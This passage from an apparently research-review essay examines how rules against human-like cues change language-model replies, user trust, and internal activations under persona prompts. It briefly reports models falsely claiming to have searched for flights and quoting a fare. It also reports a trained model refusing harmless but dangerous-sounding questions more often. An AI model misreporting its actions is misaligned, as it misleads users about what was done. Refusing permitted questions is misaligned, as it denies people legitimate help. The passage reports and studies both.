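Simplified Technical English is a more instructive comparison because it is less similar. The aerospace industry uses this restricted form of English in maintenance manuals so that mechanics whose first language isn't English don't misread them. It also excludes enthusiasm and small talk. But it limits an instruction to 20 words, gives most approved words a single meaning, doesn't let writers drop articles, and rules out most verbs ending in "-ing". "Reading the file." and "Parser fails at depth > 3." would both break its rules. Impersonal technical English therefore takes more than one form, and Miller's is closer to the notes programmers write to one another than to a manual for mechanics.

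This evidence suggests that the rules led the model to use a terse human register, but it is limited because the sentences are Miller's illustrations, and a model's actual replies may differ. A conversation that averages 267 words is also much longer than a log line or most commit messages, and it has to explain things, so the most similar human register may be that of a reference manual. Miller has published all the replies, so someone could use Nieth and colleagues' 67 linguistic features to compare them with collections of bug reports, commit messages and manuals. If the replies differed greatly from all of these, and from any plausible mixture of them, the rules would have produced a less familiar register than the illustrations suggest.

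### Wording and self-description

The prompt restricts wording, but before the rules it also states that the model has "No identity" and no preferences, intentions or feelings. Wording and self-description can vary separately. For example, "I can book that flight for you" uses the first person but doesn't imply a body or feelings, while "Still tired from this morning's run" implies both without a first-person pronoun.

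Some earlier work dealt with self-description alone. In *From Pixels to Personas*, Li, Hazarika and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite lines of dialogue to remove any claim to a body, a relationship with the user, feelings or opinions, or a human life history. They also compared existing replies and found that those with such claims used "I" more often but were less polite than those without. That would make sense if much of the politeness came from dialogues about booking restaurants and flights, where speakers have little reason to mention their personal lives. Miller's rules remove politeness as a human cue, but in these data the replies with less human self-descriptions were the more polite ones.

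Because Miller compared the whole prompt with no prompt, the experiment can't show which part had the effect. That would take at least two more conditions, one with only the rules and one with only the statement about identity. A condition with only a request for short answers would also be useful. The rules probably account for most of the change in wording, since they list the features to avoid, but that is a guess.

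The statement about identity also includes an inaccurate claim, that nothing exists for the model beyond the text in front of it. Miller concedes that this is a simplification, because the model's parameters also hold what it learned in training. The statement also doesn't stop a model from talking about itself. Asked about the status of its own knowledge, Claude Opus 4.6, running under the same rules, wrote several paragraphs on why its accuracy depends on its training data and the prompt. It added that a different conversation could have produced the opposite account with equal fluency, and ended, "This section is subject to the same constraint." The passage has no "I", apology or stated feeling, but it would still count as self-assessment in DeVrio and colleagues' taxonomy, and many readers would imagine a scrupulous author behind it.

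### What terse styles do to the answers

Miller did not measure whether the answers stayed correct and complete. The missing half of the words may have been padding or may have included explanations and warnings that a programmer needed.

The prompt's examples suggest that removing human cues could also remove some content. "It would be better to use a hash map" is a recommendation. "Hash map: O(1) lookup. Array: O(n)." means that lookup time stays about the same as a hash map grows, but increases as an array grows. An experienced programmer will infer the recommendation, but a beginner may not. "Might be" conveys doubt, whereas "Unverified" means only that nobody has checked. The prompt also replaces "I verified that the test passes." with "The test passes.", which omits that somebody ran the test. This fits poorly with the aim of getting programmers to check.

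Better evidence comes from people who want short answers because they are cheaper. Providers charge for model output by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and a popular add-on called Caveman is advertised as saving 65 per cent of output tokens by making a coding assistant talk like a caveman. A blog post, *Caveman*, quotes an example: "Bug in auth middleware. Token expiry check use < not <=." The post compares it with the abbreviated satellite messages in Michael Crichton's 1980 novel *Congo*, whose characters also kept messages short because transmission was expensive. Cost can explain the missing articles, but it hardly explains "use" for "uses", which comes from how cavemen talk in cartoons and films.

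Other terse prompts leave out the joke. *Caveman Mode*, from GitHub's Awesome Copilot, allows at most one sentence per thought and rules out greetings, summaries and "meta-commentary". These rules overlap considerably with Miller's, although their purpose is to save tokens. The results can also be similar. *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks* (Cavaglione, 2026) quotes Claude Haiku 4.5 starting a task with "I'll start by understanding the codebase structure" and, under the Caveman prompt, with "Examining repo structure", which has the same form as "Reading the file." One quotation proves little, but it suggests that asking for brevity can be enough to remove the "I".

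Two tests on programming tasks found no clear loss of quality, though they could have missed a small one. JetBrains' *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5 with and without Caveman on 82 tasks. With Caveman, the model did better on 8, worse on 10 and equally well on 64. In Cavaglione's test, Haiku solved 83 of 92 tasks with the prompt and 86 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

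The tests also contained little prose for the style to change. A coding agent mostly writes code and commands for other programs, which Caveman leaves alone, so the savings were only 8.5 per cent in JetBrains' test and 14 per cent in Cavaglione's. Cavaglione found that prose made up 13 per cent of the model's normal output. Changing the register of that prose might not harm the code but might still spoil an explanation written for a person.

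Cavaglione also makes the stronger claim that the style changes how the model works. Haiku solved 79 of the tasks under both conditions, but only three pairs of solutions were identical, and typically about a third of the changed lines appeared in both. However, Cavaglione didn't run the ordinary prompt twice to see how much its solutions vary. JetBrains did repeat some tasks, and under both conditions, individual tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others. One would expect different code from running the same model twice, even without a change in style.

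In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) had eight models answer questions that have short, checkable answers, either in full sentences or in a telegraphic style without articles, prepositions, conjunctions or verbs such as "might". The effect on accuracy depended on the model and on how much grammar was removed. On school maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent in full sentences and 97.4 per cent in telegraphic style. GPT-4o improved from 91.5 to 95.6 per cent, but a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 82.4 to 72.3 per cent. When the instructions allowed only nouns and numbers, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 96.9 to 48.9 per cent on easy science questions, while GPT-4o hardly changed.

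The wording around a correct answer changed more often than the answer did. Across six of the models, 52 per cent of all telegraphic replies were correct but failed a test of agreement with the same model's full reply. In this test, another model judged whether each text implied the other. A reply can fail just by leaving out a step, so the figure is less serious than it sounds. When Adeyemi and colleagues controlled for length by cutting the full replies to the size of the telegraphic ones, the figure rose to 80 per cent. But cutting off the end of a worked solution often removes its conclusion, so this control may have created disagreements of its own. Adeyemi and colleagues describe the result as a difference in surface text and don't claim that the meaning changed.

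They also removed the same kinds of words from the questions instead, leaving the models free to answer normally. Accuracy usually fell. Three of the four commercial models wrote replies that were 10 to 18 tokens longer on average, and the fourth model's replies stayed about the same length. So a user who writes tersely may not get a terse reply. This differs from the length matching that Blevins and colleagues found, perhaps because the models had to infer what the incomplete questions meant.

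Brevity may even improve accuracy in some cases. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that a word limit raised the accuracy of large models by 26 percentage points and attributed the gain to less overthinking. That gain applies only to the 7.7 per cent of problems on which large models had done worse than small ones. Selecting problems for those failures gave almost any change of prompt more room to help the large models than to hurt them. A different prompt of normal length would have been a useful control.

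All these tests use tasks whose answers a program can check. They would not measure a loss like the one in ChatGPT's Efficient reply about the unanswered message, which left out the reassurance and advice in the Friendly version.

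## How human a text sounds, and how readers respond

Only readers can say whether an answer sounds like a person, though a program can check whether it is right. Rules against human cues are mainly meant to change how human a text sounds to readers. Researchers have studied this impression by scoring texts and by questioning people who have just talked to a chatbot.

### Scoring the voice behind a text

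HumT, the score that Cheng and colleagues introduced in *HUMT DUMT*, treats a text as something that somebody said. The method takes the first 300 characters and puts "He said", "She said" and "It said" in front of them in turn. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, then estimates how probable the text is in each position:

HumT = log(probability after "he said" or "she said" ÷ probability after "it said")

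Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Happy to help!" has a probability of 6 in a million after "he said", 10 in a million after "she said" and 4 in a million after "it said". The average for the two human pronouns is 8, which is twice the figure for "it", and the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. Now suppose a line of code has a probability of 1 in a billion after either human pronoun and 2 in a billion after "it said". The ratio is a half, so the score is −0.69. The code is far less probable than the greeting in every position, but only the ratio counts. (The published formula adds the figures for "he" and "she", which would raise every score by 0.69. Averaging them makes 0 the neutral point, which is how Cheng and colleagues read the scores.)

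Human-written code scores as non-human because stories and news reports very rarely show anyone speaking code, even though people wrote the code that GPT-2 learned from. The sentence "You can call me Claude." scores as human, even though a language model wrote it, because it sounds like one individual talking to another.

Texts with high HumT scores tend to use "I", verbs and warm vocabulary, while those with low scores tend to use numbers, long words and long sentences. Cheng and colleagues relate this to the contrast between intimate speech and impersonal writing, which they take partly from Biber. Humans produce both, so a model whose score falls has probably moved from something like conversation towards something like a reference book. A low score is therefore evidence that a text is non-human in cues, but hardly any evidence that it is non-human in distribution. Because of the 300-character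 limit, the score takes in a friendly opening but not "Hope this helps!" at the end of a long reply.

Cheng and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts and found that models scored lower than people on human-like tone. They also found that model replies scored higher than general web text, and infer that the human-like tone comes from post-training rather than from the web pages that models learn from first. That is plausible, but most web pages aren't replies to anyone, so a base model's answers to the same prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

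They also replaced the pronouns with other phrases to measure social impressions. For closeness, they compared phrases like "my friend said" with "the stranger said", and for status, verbs like "demanded" with verbs like "asked". In model replies, HumT correlated with closeness at 0.87, status at −0.80, femininity at 0.47 and warmth at 0.45. By these measures, the more human a reply sounds, the more it resembles something said by a low-status friend rather than by a stranger with some authority. The method may account for part of these correlations, because GPT-2 produces all the scores, "she said" contributes to two of them, and a question such as "How can I help?" follows "he asked" more naturally than "he demanded", whatever the speaker's status.

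### Whether people prefer the less human reply

Cheng and colleagues then scored more than 400,000 examples from five datasets that record which of two replies was preferred. In all five, the preferred replies sounded less human on average, but the difference was small, at most about 4 per cent. One of the datasets contains ratings from an AI model rather than from people. For greetings, the preferred replies sounded slightly more human, but the difference was not statistically significant.

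The paired replies also differ in more than tone. In one pair, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected reply offers to help, and the preferred one lists ways to do it. Almost anyone would choose the second, whatever they thought of friendliness. The datasets therefore show that people tend to like replies with a human-like tone less, but not that the tone is the reason.

DumT, the training method in the same paper, is a better test because it changes the tone deliberately. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the other. Cheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply had the lower HumT score. They trained a second copy on 500 random pairs as a control. The DumT model's replies scored lower on HumT than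 those of the control or the original model.

Cheng and colleagues report that this did not sacrifice performance. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two answers, the original scored 0.65, the control 0.68 and DumT 0.70, so more than half of the gain came from preference training of any kind. Scores on individual parts of the benchmark changed much more, in both directions. On one set of easy chat comparisons, DumT fell from 0.91 to 0.12, and the control fell almost as far. Cheng and colleagues point out that the "right" answers in the chat sets tend to sound more human, while in one set of maths problems "I" appears in 94 per cent of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. A model could therefore gain or lose many points on these tests through style alone. DumT's loss on harmless questions that sound dangerous is harder to dismiss. It favoured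 an answer over a refusal 49 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for both other models.

On 500 prompts where DumT's reply sounded clearly less human than the original, human readers showed no significant preference, choosing DumT's reply 40 per cent of the time and the original 36 per cent. Some missed the friendliness, while others found the plain replies more to the point. One, reading advice on how to tell a child about a death, disliked an apology from a system that feels nothing.

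Changing a model's tone can also fail to remove a misleading claim. When asked for a cheap flight from Rome to Vienna, both models wrote that they had searched, though apparently neither could. DumT's response quoted a fare of €69.99, and a reader preferred it because it was less wordy.

Cheng and colleagues also tried simply instructing the model to sound less human. Readers disliked the results, which often seemed "mechanical" or "robotic". The researchers guess that mentioning human closeness in the prompt makes the model's writing stilted. This fits the idea that the robot voice imitates an absent character, since an instruction evokes that character and 500 examples of plain prose do not.

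### Cues that appear later in a conversation

All these scores come from single replies. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) tracked 14 behaviours over five turns. These included using "I", claiming feelings, a body or a past, and building a relationship through empathy or by affirming the user's feelings. A model playing the user opened each of 960 conversations with a message likely to draw out such behaviour, for example by asking what the chatbot had enjoyed as a child. Other models then labelled the replies. The four chatbots tested, all from 2024, behaved similarly. "I" and affirmation each appeared in more than half of every chatbot's messages. Conversations about friendship and life coaching contained the most human-like behaviour.

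For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. This doesn't show that the behaviours need time to develop, because four of the five turns come after the first. A behaviour with the same small chance of appearing on every turn would have about 80 per cent of its first appearances after turn one. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a human-like reply was more likely when the previous reply was human-like, though a personal topic could produce both.

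Their warning about short tests still holds. If a cue has a 5 per cent chance of appearing on each turn, it will appear in about 10 per cent of two-turn conversations and 64 per cent of twenty-turn ones. The near-total lack of cues in Miller's two-turn programming conversations is therefore weak evidence that cues would be rare in a long session, and weaker evidence that they would be rare with a user who wants comfort.

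Ibrahim and colleagues then tested whether people notice these behaviours. They had 1,101 people talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes under one of two prompts. In the first, they told the model to use "I", present itself as sentient and embodied, and befriend the user. In the second, they forbade all of this, much as Miller's rules do. The average rating for human-likeness was 4.00 out of 5 with the first prompt and 3.25 with the second. On the scale from "unconscious" to "conscious", the averages were 3.83 and 3.23, so even with the second prompt the rating was slightly closer to "conscious". All participants knew they were talking to an AI system.

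No group talked to Gemini without special instructions, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from adding cues and how much from removing them. The extreme version agreed to go for a run if the user suggested it, which ordinary assistants seldom do, so the effect of removing cues from an ordinary assistant is probably smaller than 0.75 points.

### Whether a colder manner lowers trust

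Other experiments used less extreme contrasts and also measured trust. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people consult an automated investment adviser. The adviser's picture, name and writing style could each be human or machine-like, and the machine-like style was distant and procedural. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a name, wrote warmly and informally, asked follow-up questions and replied after varying delays. The least human-like version was neutral, quick and factual.

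In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used prompts to vary a chatbot's warmth and competence separately, each at three levels. The 58 people in this part of the study tried every combination. The table gives the effects as a percentage of each rating scale's length, since some studies used five-point scales and others used seven-point scales.

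| Experiment | What became more human-like | Rise in perceived human-likeness | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth, from lowest to highest | 22% | Rise of 10% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | "I", feelings, body, friendship | 19% | Not measured |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, tone, timing, warmth | 10% | None overall |
| Reani and colleagues | Manner of writing | 5% | No direct effect |

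The larger effects come from stronger contrasts. Kadambi and colleagues' participants could compare a cold chatbot and a warm one within minutes, while Reani and colleagues' participants saw only one version. In the investment study, writing style still mattered more than a photograph, and calling the adviser "David" instead of giving it a number made no difference.

Trust changed much less than perceived human-likeness. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had participants decide how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, with real rewards at stake. Participants entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. The overall results may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, and Japanese participants reported less in one of the human-like versions, but each version had only about 100 participants per country.

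Smaller experiments had similar results. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), trust did not differ significantly among eight chatbot personalities, although a pessimistic attitude lowered it slightly. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), giving three AI advisers faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly affect the accuracy of people's decisions. With about 30 people per task in the human-like condition, that experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

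Reani and colleagues find that people who saw the adviser as more human also trusted it more, and they argue that human-like design affects trust through this perception. But they assigned people to designs and only measured how human the adviser seemed. Someone who likes chatbots might rate it highly on both humanness and trust, whatever the design.

### From friend to cold expert

A cold manner might give readers the impression of a different kind of mind. The clearest evidence comes from Kadambi and colleagues, who found that raising competence from its lowest to its highest level increased trust by 2.3 points out of 7 but had no significant effect on perceived human-likeness. Warmth affected perceived human-likeness more than it affected trust. A cold but competent assistant would therefore seem less like a person but keep most of its users' trust.

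The HumT results are consistent with this, since the less human replies sounded like a distant speaker of higher status. Cheng and colleagues also found that, among replies models had written to talk people out of conspiracy theories, the more convincing ones were less warm, less intimate and less feminine. Those replies may also have differed in their arguments, but their cool tone didn't stop them from persuading people.

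Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived competence or intelligence between their versions, so "from friend to cold expert" may still overstate the change by implying that a model seems more expert once it seems less friendly. Removing warmth seems to make readers see the model less as a friend while leaving their opinion of its expertise about the same. That helps a developer who is worried about emotional attachment, but it does much less for one who is worried that users believe wrong answers.

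Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant effect on perceived consciousness either, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop of 0.6 points. The most likely explanation is that the chatbots described themselves differently. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues barred every version from claiming human traits, while Ibrahim and colleagues' human-like version presented itself as sentient. Readers may judge a chatbot's consciousness by what it claims about itself, but judge its human-likeness by its tone as well. The two studies used different models and countries, so confirming this would require a single experiment that varies both claims and tone. None of these experiments varied "I" on its own, so they don't show what effect the pronoun has.

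Some of the cues that readers notice most are difficult to remove. In an earlier survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that 68 per cent rated GPT-4o as human-like and 75 per cent as conscious, although it had been instructed not to claim human traits. They then asked people to explain in their own words what had or hadn't felt human. About 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent how well the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22 per cent its speed. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. Banning certain words would not directly change any of the three common cues, and developers are unlikely to want a chatbot that is worse at following a conversation.

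Telling people what the system is may have a different effect from changing how it writes. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions. The machine and tool videos did not reduce these attributions compared with no video, but in a second experiment with 604 people, the machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. Presenting a model as a machine can apparently make people more careful without changing how much of a mind they think the model has.

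Much may also depend on the user. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) simulated 23,400 conversations in which language models played both user and assistant. About a third of the users' messages treated the assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking what it thought. Making the assistant more supportive or more flattering did not change this rate, but giving the user an anxious need for closeness raised it by 13 percentage points. That increase ranged from 2 to 24 points depending on which model played the user, and the study did not include an assistant colder than the default. The result is best treated as a hypothesis to test on people.

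### The case for keeping some cues

If removing human cues has only modest benefits, its drawbacks matter more. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have concentrated on the risks of human-like cues and neglected their uses. They want designers to adjust the cues to the system's abilities, the task and the user's culture. They recommend conversational language for education but less of it for finance, and empathy for mental health support but not for search engines. They cite experiments in which "I" and emotive language made a model's output seem more credible, and others in which human-like cues made customers angrier when a system failed. On this view, the problem arises when a system's manner leads users to expect more than it can do.

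Xiao and colleagues ran no experiments, and the evidence supports some of their advice better than the rest. Reani and colleagues tested a financial adviser, the kind of system for which *Humanizing Machines* recommends restraint, and found no direct effect of its manner on trust. The contrast between Brazil and Japan gives some support to the argument from culture. The argument from engagement is more doubtful. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people wrote more to the human-like chatbot, which helps the company selling it but may not benefit users.

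Many users do want human cues, though. In the ten-country survey, 76 per cent said they would prefer a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used. A difference in tasks may explain the apparent conflict with the preference for lower HumT scores. The survey participants chatted about food and said what sort of conversation partner they would like, whereas the HumT data mostly record choices between two answers to a question.

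The better reason to keep a human-sounding cue is that it carries information. Xiao and colleagues observe that statements of uncertainty can stop users from expecting too much, and Miller's rules would remove most of the usual ways of expressing uncertainty. The wording needs care, since Xiao and colleagues also report that "maybe" sounds polite to Americans and evasive to Koreans.

Empathy can also convey information. Kadambi and colleagues had another 57 people talk to chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy, working out what the user feels and appearing to share the feeling. Both made the chatbot seem more human. Working out the feeling also raised trust by about half a point out of 7 and perceived usefulness by nearly a point, while appearing to share it had no significant effect on trust or usefulness. An assistant could therefore leave out "I feel for you" and still recognise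 that an hour without a reply can seem very long to the person waiting.

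## What a persona instruction changes inside the model

A model told to be a robot could produce the same cold reply in different ways. It might arrive at its usual answer and change the wording at the last moment, or the instruction might affect most of the processing that leads to the answer. Readers can't tell which happened from the reply alone, but with open models, researchers can investigate by recording the numbers the model computes as it produces the reply.

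### Comparing two sets of activations

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "Michael Jordan plays". One layer carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", a later one adds what the model has learned about Michael Jordan, and the final vector makes "basketball" a likely next word. The vectors at a given layer are called that layer's activations.

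A system prompt can alter the activations of every token after it, because the layers draw on earlier tokens. Each vector may contain thousands of numbers that mean little individually, so researchers need a summary of how much they have changed. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, use a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same query through a model with and without a system prompt. For each layer, a table X holds the activations from one run, with a row for each token and a column for each number in the vector, and Y holds those from the other run. They subtract each column's average and then calculate:

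CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. In effect, the formula measures how well the similarities between all pairs of tokens in one run match those in the other. A score of 1 means the pattern of similarities is the same in both runs, and 0 means the two patterns have nothing in common.

Suppose a layer has only one number per token, and three tokens have the values −1, 0 and 1. If a persona changes these to −2, 0 and 2, the CKA is still 1, because the tokens keep their positions relative to one another. If it changes them to 0, −1 and 1, the CKA falls to 0.25. If it changes them to 4, 5 and 6, the CKA is 1, because CKA subtracts the average, which removes the shift of 5. CKA can therefore miss a change that affects every token equally, and a general change of tone might partly be such a change.

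### How many layers a persona changes

Usama and Chang tested 17 post-trained open models with 20 system prompts and 100 queries. They averaged the CKA for each layer over the queries and counted a layer as changed if the average was below 0.95. They call the share of changed layers "penetration depth":

penetration = number of layers with average CKA below 0.95 ÷ total number of layers

The CKA between activations under identical prompts averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The paper puts the threshold about 300 standard deviations below that average, but the correct number from these figures is about 16. That gap is still far more than chance variation would produce.

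The table gives averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| System prompt | Layers changed |
|---|---|
| "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 61.2% |
| "You are an expert Python programmer. Only write code, no explanations." | 54.5% |
| "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 47.8% |
| "You are a kindergarten teacher. Explain everything simply." | 36.2% |
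| All persona prompts | 50.3% |
| Format prompts, such as a request for bullet points | 44.5% |
| Minimal prompts, such as "Respond to the user." | 4.9% |

One of the four minimal prompts was empty and presumably changed nothing, so the other three would average about 6.5 per cent, still far below the figure for the personas. The gap also varies by model. Persona prompts changed 81.5 per cent of the layers in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 33 per cent in a Qwen model of nearly the same size.

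These results show that a persona's effects are not generally limited to the last few layers. Usama and Chang tested a version of that idea, that system prompts affect only the first layers and the last two or three, and it failed for 14 of the 17 models. In the large Llama model, a persona changed about 65 of the 80 layers.

However, a layer's output can change even when the layer itself does nothing different, because each layer adds to the vector it receives and so carries forward changes made in earlier layers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tracked how the directions that distinguish personas develop through the layers. These directions changed gradually at first, shifted sharply at layer 20 of a 28-layer Qwen model and layer 14 of a 32-layer Llama model, and then stayed stable to the end. A few layers could therefore produce most of the change while many others pass it on.

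Usama and Chang suggest that penetration grows with the distance between the requested register and the model's default one. That fits the order of the four personas, but the two that changed the most layers also restrict the reply to verse or code. Format prompts, which describe no character, changed nearly as many layers as personas did. The grumpy old man prompt is the clearest case of a persona having an effect apart from format, since it gives no instruction about how to write and still changed almost half of the layers.

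All four personas are human, so the experiment doesn't show how deep an instruction like "You are a ship's computer" would go. Of the prompts closest to a machine persona, the experiment counted "You are an AI" as a minimal prompt, which is reasonable because a post-trained model already presents itself as one. It counted a request for replies in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, as a format prompt. The experiment also measured only how models process the prompt and query, not what happens as they write the reply.

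CKA also does not show which features of the text a changed layer represents, or whether the change affects the output. To test the effect on the output, Usama and Chang used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another. They ran each model with a system prompt but replaced the activations of the five most changed layers with those from a run without the prompt, then did the same for the five least changed layers. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the activations of the most changed layers had the larger effect.

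This evidence is weaker than it seems. The least changed layers had almost the same activations in both runs, so swapping them could hardly have made much difference. The experiment also scored replies to ten programming requests by the share of output lines that looked like code, so a grumpy persona could disappear completely without affecting the score.

### What changes in those layers

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, give better causal evidence that a persona takes effect early. Their system prompts differed by a single word, such as "good student" and "bad student". In a small Llama model, the largest effects came from the components that process each token separately in layers 1 to 3 and those that move information between tokens in layers 9 to 11. In the first layer, swapping only the persona word's activations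 had nearly the same effect as swapping those of the whole prompt. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers encode what the word implies and the middle layers apply it to the question. They also scored answers to multiple-choice questions rather than manner, but a persona that only adjusted the wording at the end would not produce this pattern.

A persona can also change how the model relates one concept to another. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and recorded its activations for 9,493 common words three-quarters of the way through the layers. They made an axis for "good" and "bad" by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposed words, and one for "liberal" and "conservative" in the same way. Without a system prompt, a word's position on one axis was almost unrelated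 to its position on the other (a correlation of 0.02). Words on the liberal side tended to be on the good side under the liberal persona (0.75), as did words on the conservative side under the conservative persona (0.79).

Kozlowski and colleagues took the activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, so some of this shift may reflect the upcoming answer. When they averaged over the whole message instead, they found nearly the same pattern at about half the strength. Most relations between words stayed the same, with "lawyer" close to "attorney" under both personas. The changes were similar in all eight models tested. They also resembled the differences between two simpler models of word meaning, one trained on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones. So these personas change more than wording, but the changes follow associations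 already present in human writing.

A robot persona has no comparable body of writing by robots to follow. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested one on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They told the model to be a janitor, an English teacher, a factory assembly robot or a dog called Poppy, and gave it thousands of messages in which users expressed emotions. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break the model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to something recognisable. To find out what a feature did, they strengthened or weakened it and had another model describe how the replies changed.

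The personas and the Assistant became less alike in the deeper layers. All five speakers shared 24 of the 108 features that Danilov and colleagues selected at layer 9, but only 9 of the 196 at layer 22. Features for tone and subject matter accounted for most of the separation. The robot gained features that the researchers labelled "robots" and "analytical", while the dog gained "young child" and "childlike", so the model seems to represent a talking dog partly as a human child.

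All four personas also kept features that produce the Assistant's habits. One of these, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active at least 99.5 per cent of the time for every persona, including the factory robot. The robot had the strongest Assistant features of the four, although its tone and subject matter were the least like the Assistant's at layer 22. Characters in stories the model wrote mostly lacked these features, even though they also said "I". A robot persona therefore looks like the Assistant with some robotic traits added, as one would expect if the robot voice is a case of referee design.

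The emotional messages may have exaggerated this result because they invite comforting replies. A robot persona asked about file sizes might retain less of the Assistant's character. Danilov and colleagues reproduced their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B, but both models are small. The labels also depend partly on another model's description of each feature's effect.

### Where non-human roles fall

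Four personas are too few to show how non-human characters relate to human ones in general. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested 275 roles, from editor and teenager to ghost, hive and void, on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4 helped draw up the list and wrote five system prompts for each role. Each of the three models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role, and another model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all.

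Lu and colleagues then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the successful replies. The resulting role vector represents the model's state when it plays, say, a hive. A role could have two vectors, one for full and one for partial performances. CKA subtracts this average, so the two methods detect different kinds of change.

Principal component analysis of the role vectors shows the main ways in which roles differ. The first direction it finds is the one along which the vectors are most spread out. Each later direction is at right angles to the earlier ones and accounts for as much of the remaining spread as possible. Each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors, but just 4 directions account for 70 per cent of the spread in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

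The first direction is similar in all three models. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are at one end, with the default Assistant almost at the extreme, and bards, hermits and ghosts are at the other end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default Assistant's activations and the average activations of the fully played roles. This axis is much the same as the first direction.

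For Qwen and Llama, Lu and colleagues list the five roles nearest each end of the first three directions. The table shows where non-human roles appear among them.

| Model and direction | Non-human roles | Other roles at that end | Roles at the opposite end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first | Ghost, wraith, leviathan | Hermit, bard | Tutor, consultant |
| Qwen, second | Swarm, hive, egregore, crystalline | Purist | Teenager, influencer |
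| Llama, second | Swarm, hive, egregore | Avatar, synthesizer | Teenager, comedian |
| Qwen, third | Robot | Hacker, spy, smuggler | Counselor, healer |
| Llama, third | Robot, virus, void | Mathematician, examiner | Idealist, evangelist |

An egregore is a group mind in occult tradition. Lu and colleagues also place the whale at the far end of the first direction, with the ghost, the hermit and the pilgrim. Gemma's positions are less certain, because they give the same list for the post-trained model in one place and for the base model in another.

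The most relevant role here is the robot, which in Llama lies near two human roles, the mathematician and the examiner, and at the opposite end from the idealist. The model therefore seems to represent robotic speech largely as an extreme of human detachment. This agrees with the evidence that readers hear a more distant speaker in a reply with fewer human cues.

The hive and the swarm fit less well. In Qwen, four of the five roles at their end of the direction are non-human, the exception being the purist, and the roles at the opposite end are all human. Lu and colleagues interpret this direction as running from collective to individual, but it could equally run from non-human to human. Even then, the non-human roles would lie on a scale that also includes people rather than form a separate cluster.

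Lu and colleagues also tested whether these directions come from post-training. They gave the post-trained Gemma's replies to the base model and repeated the analysis. The first three directions were very similar in the two models, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, where 1 would mean identical. Because the base model was processing text that the post-trained model had written, the test shows that it already distinguishes the roles in much the same way, but not that it would play a hive or a robot as the post-trained model does.

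The base models' own writing is better evidence. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from post-trained models and added it to the activations of base models, a technique called steering. When the steered base models continued openings such as "My job is to", they more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a spiritual purpose. So the Assistant end of the axis had human associations before post-training taught the model to call itself an AI.

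### The voice far from the Assistant

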